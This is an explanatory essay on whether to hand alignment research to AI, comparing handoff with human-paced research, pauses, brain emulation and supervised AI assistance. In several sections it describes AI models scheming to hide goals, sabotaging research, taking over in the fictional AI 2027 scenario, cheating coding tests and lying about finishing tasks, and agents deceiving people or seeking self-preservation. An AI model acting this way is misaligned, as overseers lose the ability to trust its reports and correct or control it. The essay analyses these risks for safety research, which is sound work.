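# The Alternatives to Handing Alignment Research to AI, and How They Change the Estimated Risk

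## What is an AI handoff, and what would never making one rule out?

An AI handoff is the point at which people let AI systems do nearly all the work of aligning later AI systems, managing the risks around them and setting strategy. The idea comes from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including where nobody can check what the systems do. Some researchers think AI companies may soon have to decide whether to make a handoff. They disagree about whether anyone ever should and, less obviously, about what refusing would involve.

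Checking is the hard part of alignment. Developers can correct a model on questions whose answers they know. They have much less to go on when the work is beyond them, or when they could never safely stage the situation, such as a model running a company's security for real. A model might also pass every test because it is scheming, which means it hides goals of its own and behaves well until it can act on them. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming, compares a scheming model to an insider threat, since it would appear to help people while covertly working against them. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence against scheming, because a scheming model would behave well too.

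The case for giving alignment research to AI systems that are themselves under suspicion is mostly about speed. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that leading AI companies have begun to use their own models to build the next ones. Hobbhahn gives two measures of this at Anthropic. Anthropic's model, Claude, was leading 26% of the company's internal AI research and development by September 2026, up from under 1% in February. And when given the task of speeding up the code that trains a small model, Claude made it three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. If AI speeds up research on capabilities (what a model is able to do) while people still do alignment research at human speed, each new model is likely to be less well understood than the last when it arrives.

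### What the AIs would take over

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and Stastny (2026) describe a handoff as deferring to AIs on almost everything. Deferring means acting on an AI's judgment without being able to check it, and people can do it on one task or on many. In a handoff, the AIs would do virtually all the work of developing more capable and aligned successors, manage outside risks, and make the strategic decisions.

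The outcome of a handoff depends heavily on the successors the AIs build. The AIs would design, train and test the next generation, and decide how to divide their effort between its alignment and its abilities. Even if they were imperfect, AIs that started out aligned and wise enough would make each generation more aligned and wiser than the last. Greenblatt and Stastny call this range of good-enough starting points a "Basin of Good Deference". They are fairly confident that something like it exists, but unsure how hard it is to get into. A scheming AI would start outside the basin and have an excellent opportunity to pass its own goals on to its successors.

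Outside risks are dangers that don't come from the AIs that receive the handoff, such as misaligned AIs at another company, foreign adversaries, terrorists with access to a powerful model, and a public debate so degraded by AI that nobody can find out what is true. The AIs would have to deal with these in time, which roughly means staying ahead of rivals, either by slowing them down or by moving faster. Their chances therefore depend heavily on lead time, which is how long a developer or country can delay before a rival catches up. Greenblatt and Stastny think that, given a good start and a lead of about a month, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of coping, partly because the AIs could gain more time by negotiating with adversaries, sabotaging them or pressing for new policy. Greenblatt and Stastny put a question mark after that number, and it excludes the risk of failing to get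 a good start, which may be the larger part of the danger. They also say that deferring to AIs in a rush poses huge risks.

Strategy covers when to build a more capable AI, how to divide effort between alignment and outside risks, and whether to build a successor at all. Nobody gets quick feedback on these choices. People would struggle to tell a wise answer from a merely persuasive one, which makes it difficult to train an AI to give wise answers.

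People would still keep some powers. Greenblatt and Stastny want the AIs to remain open to correction by some group of people, and they want people to keep making long-run choices, such as how to govern the Earth. The handoff can also happen in stages. Under partial deference, people defer to AI on some tasks and do or check the rest. For instance, they might let AIs run the technical research but keep strategy for themselves until later models are better at it.

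*three thoughts on civilisational handoff* also suggests that AIs might end a handoff by giving decisions back, perhaps because they concluded that people had overestimated the outside risks, or because they could not make more capable versions of themselves trustworthy. One reader replied that institutions can formally survive while their staff lose the skills needed to take back control. That seems right, so a plan for a temporary handoff would have to keep people practised in making the decisions they hand over.

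### Trust handoff and decision handoff

*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, March 2026) distinguishes two kinds of handoff, which can happen at different times. In a trust handoff, AIs could do irreversible harm if they chose to, and people rely on them not to. In a decision handoff, AIs make the important decisions in practice, even if people formally approve them.

His small example of trust is a programmer who has Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, write most of a codebase. The tool could insert security holes that the programmer would never notice, but the programmer assumes it won't. His large example comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional account of how AI development might go. By September 2027 in that story, a company named OpenBrain is running many thousands of copies of Agent-4, a system that is better than people at all kinds of coding and hacking. Agent-4 has been heavily involved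 in the security of its own network and now has the job of designing and aligning its successor. It appears to be obedient, but if it isn't, Agent-4 and its descendants may well end up controlling the world.

A small example of a decision handoff is another programmer who stops choosing how to organise the code, gives Claude a goal, and accepts whatever comes back unless it is obviously insane. *AI 2027* describes a large one, set in July 2028, in which an American army of superintelligences (AIs that far outperform the best people at almost every intellectual task) obeys a human Oversight Committee. The AIs negotiate a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart by themselves. The committee doesn't object, because each time its members objected in the past, the AIs patiently persuaded them otherwise. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king with a trusted grand vizier. The king's word is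 still law, but the vizier's views are a better guide to whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour.

The example of Agent-4 shows that people can hand trust to AIs before they hand over decisions. Human executives and politicians are still arguing and issuing orders, and the AIs are still carrying them out, months after the AIs could have taken over. Kokotajlo finds the reverse hard to picture, because it would require controls good enough to stop AIs from seizing power even while they made every important decision. He also explains why somebody might trust AIs but refuse to let them make the decisions. A nonprofit's board may be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to them or resist dismissal, and still reject the candidate for having different values or a greater appetite for risk.

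He wanted partly to stop companies from evading the criticism that they plan to hand off to AI as soon as possible. He expects a company to answer that the AIs will stay in the data centre and people will make all the important decisions, but both statements could be true after a trust handoff. He predicts that most of the people in charge of AI programmes will hand off trust too early and decisions too late.

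The deference that Greenblatt and Stastny describe involves both decision handoff and a loss of control. In a comment on Kokotajlo's draft, Greenblatt equated deference with roughly 100% decision handoff, at least over safety at an AI company. Greenblatt and Stastny's definition of full deference includes the loss of control, since people would be in trouble if the AIs turned out to be badly misaligned.

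### What "never" could mean

Onni, another commenter on the draft, found both concepts ambiguous. Kokotajlo had written that in an ideal world people might avoid ever handing off trust, through some clever scheme in which AIs watch one another. But his example of a mild trust handoff was also a system in which AIs from several companies monitor one another, and things go wrong only if all of them collude. These look like the same arrangement. Onni argued that if one person says "never hand off trust" and another says it is inevitable, it is hard to tell whether they disagree. The ambiguity also invites a bad argument. Someone can claim that a very risky handoff is bound to happen, retreat when challenged to the easily defended claim that AIs running an economy could take over if they all coordinated, and then return to the original claim as if they had defended it.

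The same difficulty arises in human society. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and workers as a class could probably expropriate shareholders, yet few people would say that shareholders have "handed off trust" to workers. Onni later explained that "unfalsifiable" was a loose word for the narrower complaint that nobody can show a forecast of trust handoff by a given date was wrong unless someone defines what counts as a handoff. Onni would rather ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks and balances are, and how far power is concentrated in one AI.

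Kokotajlo disagreed that the concepts are unfalsifiable, though he agreed that it would be nice if they were easier to measure. He had already said that both kinds of handoff are matters of degree, and that he treats them as yes-or-no events only for ease of communication. The comparison with workers left him somewhat dissatisfied with his terms, and he asked for better ones. The distinction still seems to me useful for sorting cases, since Agent-4 and the Oversight Committee illustrate different problems.

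It needs to be more precise to support a rule that begins with "never", because someone who says that people should never hand off to AI may mean at least three different things.

One meaning of never making a handoff is that AIs should never be able to take over. Human approval can't satisfy this rule, because it concerns what the AIs could do. Anyone who holds it needs either controls that work on every powerful AI or a way to keep AIs weak. They must also answer Onni's question about how many AIs would have to collude before "able to take over" stops applying.

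Another is that AIs should never make decisions. This would allow people to run systems capable of overpowering them, as long as people made the real choices. The difficulty is telling whether people are really choosing or only approving what an AI has chosen. One reader of the draft proposed the term "epistemic handoff" for a president who makes all his own decisions, but bases them on briefings an AI wrote.

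Or the speaker may mean that nobody should rely on research that people cannot check. This rule is the closest to the daily work of alignment. It is also the strictest in one respect, because it forbids deferring to AI even on a single hard research question. It doesn't cover AIs in armies or governments.

A company could keep one of these rules while breaking another. Suppose its AIs work under tight controls and its staff choose every project, but the staff adopt an alignment method that none of them understands. The company breaks only the rule about checking, at least until it uses the method on a model powerful enough to escape the controls. Now suppose engineers verify every research result the AIs produce, but those AIs also run the company's network security and could take it over unnoticed. The company has kept the rule about checking but has still made a trust handoff.

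### The dispute of November 2026

The argument reached the general press in November 2026, mostly as a dispute over who decides. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents use the analogy of self-driving cars to argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing disease, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to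 AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that the Axios report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and a stronger one from statements by other Anthropic leaders.

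In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to make urgent decisions. The essay sets conditions for this, including strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming and a record of good decisions where less is at stake.

Alignment research is hard to place in this dispute because it is a task, like drug design, but whoever does it shapes what later AIs will pursue. Amodei himself treats building new AI as a special case, and gives inadequate human supervision of that work as a reason to slow down or stop.

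### Two questions about the alternatives

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, complains that AI companies reject handover without having a better plan. He considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad as handover, except not building superintelligent AI. Others may rank the options differently, but they too have to compare a handoff with a baseline, which is what would happen if nobody made the handoff.

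Arguments for handing off depend heavily on what it is compared with. Greenblatt and Stastny think full deference is probably the best strategy for developers who are in a great hurry and cannot get more time, though both would much prefer that developers had more time. In his comments on Kokotajlo's draft, Greenblatt went further and said that giving up control could be a good idea even with a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. Kokotajlo urged him in reply not to normalise trusting untrustworthy AIs merely because somebody will probably do it, but added that he too had allowed for worse alternatives and that they did not disagree much in substance.

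The alternatives differ in who does the alignment research and whether AI capabilities keep advancing in the meantime. Refusing a handoff does not by itself stop capabilities from advancing, because a developer can leave alignment research to humans while its own engineers, or its rivals, keep building more capable AI.

| Course of events | Who does the alignment research? | Do capabilities keep advancing meanwhile? |
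|---|---|---|
| Handoff soon | AIs, almost entirely | Usually yes, at a pace the AIs largely choose |
| Research at human pace | People | Yes, unless someone also slows development |
| Supervised assistance | AIs do defined tasks; people check the results and choose the agenda | Yes, unless someone also slows development |
| Slowing by one company or country | People, with or without AI help | More slowly there; rivals may carry on |
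| International pause | People, with or without AI help | Little or not at all at the frontier, while the agreement holds |
| Later handoff | People at first, with or without AI help; AIs afterwards | Depends on how people obtain the delay |

The options in these rows can be combined. A country might slow down and use supervised assistance in the time it gains, and an international pause might end in a handoff. Greenblatt and Stastny also mention a pause of several decades in which people do the alignment research themselves. They would be happy with that outcome but expect it to be harder to reach than a handoff.

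## How long would alignment research take if people did it?

In the baseline that uses the least AI, people do all the core alignment research until somebody knows how to build a safe superintelligence, though companies may build many weaker AIs along the way. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this the "humans-only path". He thinks it is the wrong path to focus on, mostly because people are slow and few of them do this work.

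### Carlsmith's comparison

Carlsmith compares the humans-only path with one in which people first build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he adapts from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. An alignment MVP is an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. People could build one without committing to a handoff, since they could keep supervising and evaluating its work.

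An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research, so it would itself count as an alignment MVP. Weaker systems probably would too, and Carlsmith assumes that they are no harder to align. Building an MVP is therefore at most as hard as building an aligned superintelligence, and people who could build the superintelligence unaided could instead build an MVP first and use its help to do the rest. The MVP path might also work where the humans-only path would fail, if people are clever enough to align an expert-level AI but not a superintelligence. Where both would work, he expects the MVP path to be faster.

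Carlsmith doubts that nearly all the difficulty lies in making the first AI researcher trustworthy, because he expects superintelligence to bring problems of its own. If he is wrong, the detour saves little. I think a bigger gap in the argument is that it compares what people could achieve on each path but leaves out what they are likely to get wrong. A company may believe it has an alignment MVP when it has a scheming AI that sabotages the research or holds back its best ideas. Carlsmith discusses both failures at length, and neither can happen if AIs do none of the research. He also concedes in a footnote that with extreme restraint on capabilities, it would make sense to go as far as possible with the labour people trust most, which would plausibly be human for a while.

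Carlsmith's preference therefore depends on how much time there is. If nobody holds capabilities back, the humans-only path works only if alignment is easy or powerful AI is a long way off. Nobody controls either condition, and Carlsmith won't count on them. People could, at least in theory, bring about a long global pause, but he thinks it unwise to rely on that too.

Carlsmith is also unsure whether anybody planned to take the humans-only path. The older idea was that people would align a "seed AI" that fell short of superintelligence and would stay aligned while it improved itself, which is a form of automated alignment research. He suspects that many critics of automating alignment research mainly think humans have to solve more of the problem before letting AIs continue. If he is right, fewer people hold the humans-only position than one would think from their slogans.

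### How many people do this work?

For 2025, Stephen McAleese counted the equivalent of about 600 full-time people in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. His count omits researchers who split their time between safety and other work.

Technical safety is also a wider field than alignment. A June 2026 post, *PSA*, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. The only exceptions it lists are the Alignment Research Center, which is pursuing an idea of Paul Christiano's; parts of Google DeepMind; some scattered academics and independents; and probably a new organisation called Sequent. It says most other safety researchers do less direct work, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks, or finding ways to control AIs that may be misaligned. One reply estimated that "probably a few hundred people" do direct alignment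 work, counting those who study how to supervise models, how to read their internal workings and how their training generalises.

The gap between "almost nobody" and "a few hundred" comes from a disagreement about whether research on today's models will apply to more powerful AI. The person who replied expects many of its lessons to stay important. Others in the thread think we can learn little about superintelligence from what works on current systems. If they are right, people have done much less of the total work so far.

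By either count, the field is small enough for one new organisation to matter. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that Sequent wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within a couple of years and hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. Sequent says in its announcement that it is unclear whether alignment will be ready by the time superintelligence is.

### The ratio of workload to lead time

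A diagram of Greenblatt's argument for early handoff, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, describes a responsible company in the lead, with a reckless rival perhaps three months away from a software-only singularity, in which AIs rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips. To deal with the rival, the leading company has to build extremely powerful AIs itself. Doing so safely would take breakthroughs in fields such as machine learning, the theory of agency and philosophy, which the diagram assumes amount to 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress. To fit that into three months, the company would have to make progress 100 to 500 times faster than normal.

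The author then asks whether AIs could work 500 times faster than people. AIs might think 50 times faster. Using 100,000 AI researchers instead of 1,000 human ones might multiply the speed by another 10 to 20, rather than 100, because extra researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. Working around the clock triples it. Multiplied together, these factors give 1,500 to 3,000. Redwood Research's Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that expert-level AIs might run more than 30 times faster than people, and using 30 instead of 50 would still give at least 900.

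The speedup from extra staff would apply to people too. If there were 100,000 human alignment researchers, and a hundredfold increase in staff made research 10 to 20 times faster, they would finish in 15 months to 12.5 years. They would miss a three-month deadline by at least a year but could meet a ten-year one.

The ratio is very sensitive to the lead time:

| Lead time | Ratio if the work takes 25 years | Ratio if the work takes 125 years |
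|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100 | 500 |
| 1 year | 25 | 125 |
| 10 years | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 50 years | 0.5 | 2.5 |

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, the US and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI, resulting in a delay of roughly ten years. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a "cautious decade spent solving alignment" before superintelligence arrives in 2040. A field of today's size would need 2.5 to 12.5 times that long to finish the work, a gap small enough that recruitment could plausibly close it.

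The range of 25 to 125 years is assumed rather than measured. The author introduces it with "if we say", warns that conclusions from this sort of model depend on unknown parameters, and denies having made Greenblatt's argument any more rigorous. The three months is also assumed, to illustrate a case where early handoff looks good. Elsewhere, the same post allows the leading company up to a year.

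It isn't clear what a year of progress means here either. The calculation for AIs starts from 1,000 people, so it probably means a year's work by a field of about that size. The total would then be 25,000 to 125,000 person-years.

### A second estimate

Dearnaley (2026), in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, reaches a similar number by a different method. He asked Claude and ChatGPT to estimate how much safety and alignment work people had done since 2001. Their answers varied a lot, so he took the widest range, 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a middle value of about 10,000. His gut feeling was that about 10% of the job was finished, or perhaps 20% leaving out the laborious detailed work, much of which he hopes AI can help with.

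The relevant figure for a path without AI help is 10%. If 10,000 person-years produced a tenth of the solution, about 90,000 person-years remain, which would take 1,000 people 90 years. The full range is about 32 to 243 years. This overlaps heavily with the range in the LessWrong diagram, but both are guesses, so their agreement is only weak evidence.

Dearnaley assumes the field is growing by about 20% a year, which would bring a job that is 10% done to about 25% in five years. If growth rose to 50% a year and stayed there, the job would be about 40% done by then. He concludes that the field is not on course to finish in time, and wants it to grow faster and, if possible, to have more time.

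His arithmetic, continued to the end, puts completion about 13 years away at 20% growth and seven or eight years away at 50%. So a growing field might do in roughly a decade what 1,000 people would need most of a century to do. This is optimistic because it assumes that new researchers are as productive as existing ones, whereas the LessWrong calculation assumes steeply falling returns. New researchers also need experienced ones to train them. Still, the estimate suggests that a decade is about the shortest delay at which it starts to look feasible for people to do the research themselves.

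### How much smaller or larger could the job be?

Dearnaley was answering a question from Chris Olah of Anthropic, who drew a scale of how hard alignment might be. The scale runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP in between. Dearnaley estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, most of it boiler inspection, and that all the rocketry that led to the Moon landings took 3.3 to 3.7 million. He thinks alignment probably falls between the two.

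The estimates span a huge range. If alignment is like steam engine safety, and people have already put in 10,000 person-years, then 1,000 people could finish in 5 to 20 years. If it is like Apollo, they would need more than 3,000 years.

Dearnaley places alignment below Apollo partly because language models learn from human writing and already answer questions about human values well. Researchers used to worry about how to specify those values precisely enough for a machine, but now the remaining problem is to make the models care about them. He also doubts that motivating a much smarter being requires methods it can't understand. He knows how hormones such as oxytocin bind him to his family, and suspects he could have weakened their effect, but he never wanted to. His own experience is weak evidence about superintelligence, and he admits there is a "vast and dangerous gap" between such experience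 and a tested method.

People would also have less work to do if they had to align only the earliest superintelligences. One commenter on *PSA* thinks this might be much easier than finding methods that work at any level of ability, and plausibly enough if those early systems have time to work out how to align their successors. This plan would still hand the rest of the work to AIs, but later.

More time may not help, however. P versus NP is an open question about whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. By Dearnaley's estimate, mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on it, but few people can do the work, and nobody can pay for the missing idea. If alignment needs a similar conceptual breakthrough, dividing person-years by headcount won't predict when it will arrive. Dearnaley doubts that it does, and expects alignment to be more like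 air or nuclear safety, where engineers keep adding precautions until the result is safe enough.

Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that people aren't smart enough to align even an expert-level AI. He also worries that experts would still disagree after far more research. Much of alignment can proceed like ordinary science, but some of it resembles philosophy or futurism, where people mostly have to judge arguments by thinking about them and have a poor record of reaching agreement. If the disagreement persisted, some of the people in charge could easily go on being wrong, and a solution would be of limited use if nobody could recognize it.

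Human research may also run short of things to study, because nobody can safely give a superintelligence the chance to take over the world to see whether it would. Commenters on *PSA* disagreed about how far theory can get without such a test. One cited general relativity as a theory that came well ahead of most of its evidence, and another called it an exception. Carlsmith is fairly relaxed about lacking this particular test, because people often make good predictions about situations they haven't tested. For example, he is confident that a man he knows well won't stab him if handed a butcher's knife.

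The dispute affects what a delay should look like. If theory and experiments on existing models are enough, capabilities development could stop completely while people work on alignment. If researchers have to study stronger models, a complete stop would eventually delay alignment research, so capabilities would have to advance slowly enough for people's understanding to stay ahead.

### Could enhanced people do it faster?

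Some people who doubt that today's researchers can solve alignment want better human researchers. The options, which Carlsmith calls "enhanced human labor" in an earlier essay, include biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and whole brain emulation, which means simulating a particular person's brain on a computer closely enough to preserve their abilities and motives. All of these should produce researchers who have human motives from the start, so nobody would have to train those motives in. As Carlsmith understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, favour a global pause followed by enhancement.

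Shulman (2023) says that enhancing people through genetic engineering would take decades to have an effect, so it matters only if powerful AI is a long way off. He expects little from brain-computer interfaces in adults, because many differences in ability arise during early brain development, and because people are limited by how fast they think rather than how fast they communicate. Enhanced people would still have biological brains, which nobody can copy or speed up.

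A brain emulation could run fast and in many copies, so it is the only one of these options that might keep up with AI. But it too is far off at the current rate. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes it as "likely a few decades away". Fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the main obstacle as a shortage of good experimental data, rather than computer hardware or algorithms.

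*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) attributes the time needed for an emulation to two tasks, scanning one person's brain, with its about 170 trillion connections, and working out the rules for how neurons respond and change. Scanning destroys the brain, since technicians have to slice it up and image it at a resolution of about 15 nanometres. With the electron microscopes that scanned a mouse brain, a human brain would take about 190,000 microscope-years, though newer optical methods might cut this to 16,000. The rules are probably harder. Scientists have had the complete wiring diagram of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, for nearly forty years and still can't emulate it faithfully. They understand how neurons pass on signals over seconds much better than how learning changes them over hours and days.

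Errors in the learning rules would weaken the main argument for emulation, because the emulation might not have quite the motives that made people trust the original person. The memo compares the effects of these errors to those of taking, for years, a drug that leaves someone recognisable but alters their personality, emotional control and ability to learn.

Emulation would also be expensive. The memo estimates that one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at up to five times human speed. Running nonstop at that speed, it would do about 22 working years of research in a calendar year, for $175 million to $700 million. At that rate, the 25,000 person-years at the low end of the LessWrong estimate would cost $200 billion to $800 billion. The memo says hundreds of billions of dollars a year already go into AI, so the price alone doesn't rule emulation out.

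The more hopeful timelines for emulation all rely on AI. The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040: Plan A* guesses, with "very low confidence", that emulation might arrive within three to five years of fairly powerful AIs, given huge amounts of AI labour, perhaps trillions of dollars, and government powers to speed up the project. The memo's best case is still about a year, because neurons take months to grow in a dish and developers would have to try the method on mice first. But that case assumes superintelligent AI is already doing everything except the physical work, and the emulated researchers are supposed to make superintelligence safe.

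So emulation on a useful timescale isn't a purely human path. People would have to check or trust the AIs' work on the emulation, and a scheming AI could tamper with the minds meant to oversee it. Shulman makes a similar point about brain implants, saying he thinks it would be bad to let an untrusted AI read from and write to them. People would rely on AIs for less than in a handoff, since the AIs would be doing neuroscience and engineering, much of which people can test, and wouldn't be setting strategy. But for three to five years, somebody would still have to keep those AIs from building more powerful ones.

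Partial success at whole brain emulation could even make things worse. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a project which solved 5% to 95% of the problem would mostly teach AI developers how to build more capable systems. Since most projects would stop in that range, funding emulation without restraining AI capabilities might shorten the time available for alignment.

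### Making capabilities wait

Leaving alignment to human researchers, enhanced or not, doesn't stop capabilities from advancing. A company that relied on human researchers and kept building more capable AI would avoid the risk that a scheming AI corrupts the research, but it would reach dangerous systems with less of the research done. It would then have to hand the research to AI in a hurry or deploy a system nobody understands.

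Human-paced research can therefore fully replace a handoff only if AI developers hold back capabilities until the research is done, whether under an international agreement or for some other reason. Based on the rough numbers available, the delay would last at least ten years and possibly many decades. People would also have to be willing to extend it if the research went badly, and to give up on superintelligence if the research never succeeded.

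## How much could AI help if people still checked its work?

Supervised assistance falls between research at human pace and a handoff. AI does defined tasks, while people check the results and choose the research agenda. For example, an AI might write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results. A researcher would then read the code, study the plot and decide what to try next. The hope is to get much of AI's speed without having to trust it, which requires checking that is fast enough to preserve the speedup and reliable enough to replace trust.

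### Which tasks can people check?

Code and proofs are the easiest parts of alignment research to check. A programmer can run code against a set of tests, and a proof-checking program can verify every step of a formal proof, even if a scheming AI wrote it. People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted and that the tests cover what matters, but that is usually much less work than writing the proof or the program.

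Experiments with quick feedback are a little harder to check. If an AI suggests a new way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, researchers can try it and see a few hours later whether the number of refusals went up. But they may not notice if the AI raised the number by cheating, for instance by training the model on the test questions.

Judgments about what the evidence shows are much harder to check. Suppose the retrained model refuses every dangerous request in the test. Somebody still has to decide how likely it is to behave well when it runs a company's real security systems and has reason to think nobody is watching. Two careful researchers could read the same results and disagree, and nobody could safely run the experiment that would show who was right.

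Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute sort research tasks in a similar way in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). A "crisp" task has a clear standard of success, so experts reliably agree on the answer, and a "fuzzy" task has no such standard. Fuzzy tasks pose little problem when people judge them reliably. For example, nobody can say exactly what makes a photograph a photograph of a bus, but people recognise buses reliably enough to train an AI to do it too. When human judgment on a fuzzy task is systematically wrong, people will approve bad work and, if they use their approvals as training data, teach the AI to produce more of it.

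Capabilities researchers face fewer such tasks. They train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. So if everyone uses the same AI assistants, capabilities researchers will probably benefit more than alignment researchers. Supervised assistance could leave alignment further behind unless developers reserve some AI labour for alignment or slow down.

Many tasks that look crisp also involve fuzzy choices. In red teaming, for example, researchers try to provoke a model into misbehaving. An AI can generate thousands of test situations and count the failures, but it also has to choose which misbehaviour to look for, how to build the situations and how to interpret what the model does. A person who checks only the code and the count will miss these choices, though the conclusion may depend on them more than on the code.

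### How errors could survive the checks

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people assess the next. Agent 0 helps gather evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys that agent and uses it in the following round.

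They think the plan could end in disaster even if the agents don't sabotage the research. They worry that a convincing but wrong safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned AI, believing it to be safe.

One source of error is that researchers can't measure alignment directly. They use proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on models deliberately made misaligned, and probes of a model's internals. Then they have to judge how much evidence each result provides about a more capable model in a situation where it could do real harm. An honest assistant could run every experiment correctly and still misjudge that evidence.

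Another is that pieces of evidence can share a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find a new agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each paper has a 50% chance of missing a scheming agent. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a wrong theory would make all ten miss it, that chance rises to about 1 in 10. A reader who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the danger about a hundredfold, even if nobody had made a mistake in any single paper.

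Human researchers make both kinds of error too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. But they expect the errors to be harder to spot in AI's work, mainly because developers train models to produce work that human judges approve of, which removes only the mistakes the judges notice. AI mistakes may also look unfamiliar. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Copies of one model share blind spots because they have the same training. And reviewers who face many AI-written papers will feel pressure to read them quickly.

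The cited evidence on current models is mostly about cruder failures. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. In OpenAI's tests on impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes present failure as success when they can't do a task. But the testers could count the lies only because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures are little evidence of how often a model makes a subtle error of judgment that its reviewers also miss, which is what the argument depends on. For now, that part of the argument rests on reasoning about how training works.

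Other sciences can correct this sort of error later. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because a developer acting on a mistaken assessment could release a dangerous AI before later research exposed the mistake. This objection is stronger for more powerful models, since a developer who misjudges a model too weak to cause a catastrophe can learn from what happens.

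### Could people get better at the hard judgments?

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AIs on work that people judge badly. One is to train an AI on a related task that people can check, and hope the skill carries over. For example, an AI that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also become good at designing new ones. But to check directly whether the skill carried over, people would have to judge the new tests, which is what they couldn't do well in the first place. A good enough theory of how training generalises would remove the need for this check, but nobody has one.

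The other way is scalable oversight, a family of methods meant to help people judge work that they couldn't judge unaided. Most of them break a hard question into easier ones, or have AIs argue against each other so that a person only has to settle the point in dispute. This could help even if some of the smaller questions still require judgment, as long as they are easier to judge than the original. Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question how far that holds for alignment research. They also say that existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine answers that are uncertain and share assumptions, as in the example of the ten papers.

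Researchers could test these methods on questions with known answers. One proposal is to give non-experts work that normally only an expert can judge, and see whether an oversight method brings them closer to the expert's verdict. Another is to have one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while a second team, with AI help, tries to find them. In a further idea, which Bowkis and colleagues call *compactification*, an AI would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its findings, so that people would have less to read. A second AI would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much those studies had preserved.

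*Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a simpler test, in which safety researchers receive faulty outputs, or a faulty model, without being told. If they miss fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to find complicated ones. The author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that something like it might. Such a test would be very valuable because it would measure how well people check AI research, instead of leaving the question to argument. But it would probably overstate how well they do, since people have to invent the flaws they plant, and the most important flaws may be ones people wouldn't think of.

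### An AI without goals

Another approach is to use a different kind of AI for the research. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world but not act in it. The leading AI companies are mostly building agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals. In some experiments, agents have deceived people or pursued goals nobody gave them, such as preserving themselves. A Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain data, another would use them to answer questions, and both would track their uncertainty.

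Bengio and his co-authors suggest that such a system could help human scientists, including those who work on AI safety. It could also serve as a guardrail for agents that other people build anyway. For example, a developer could ask it how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

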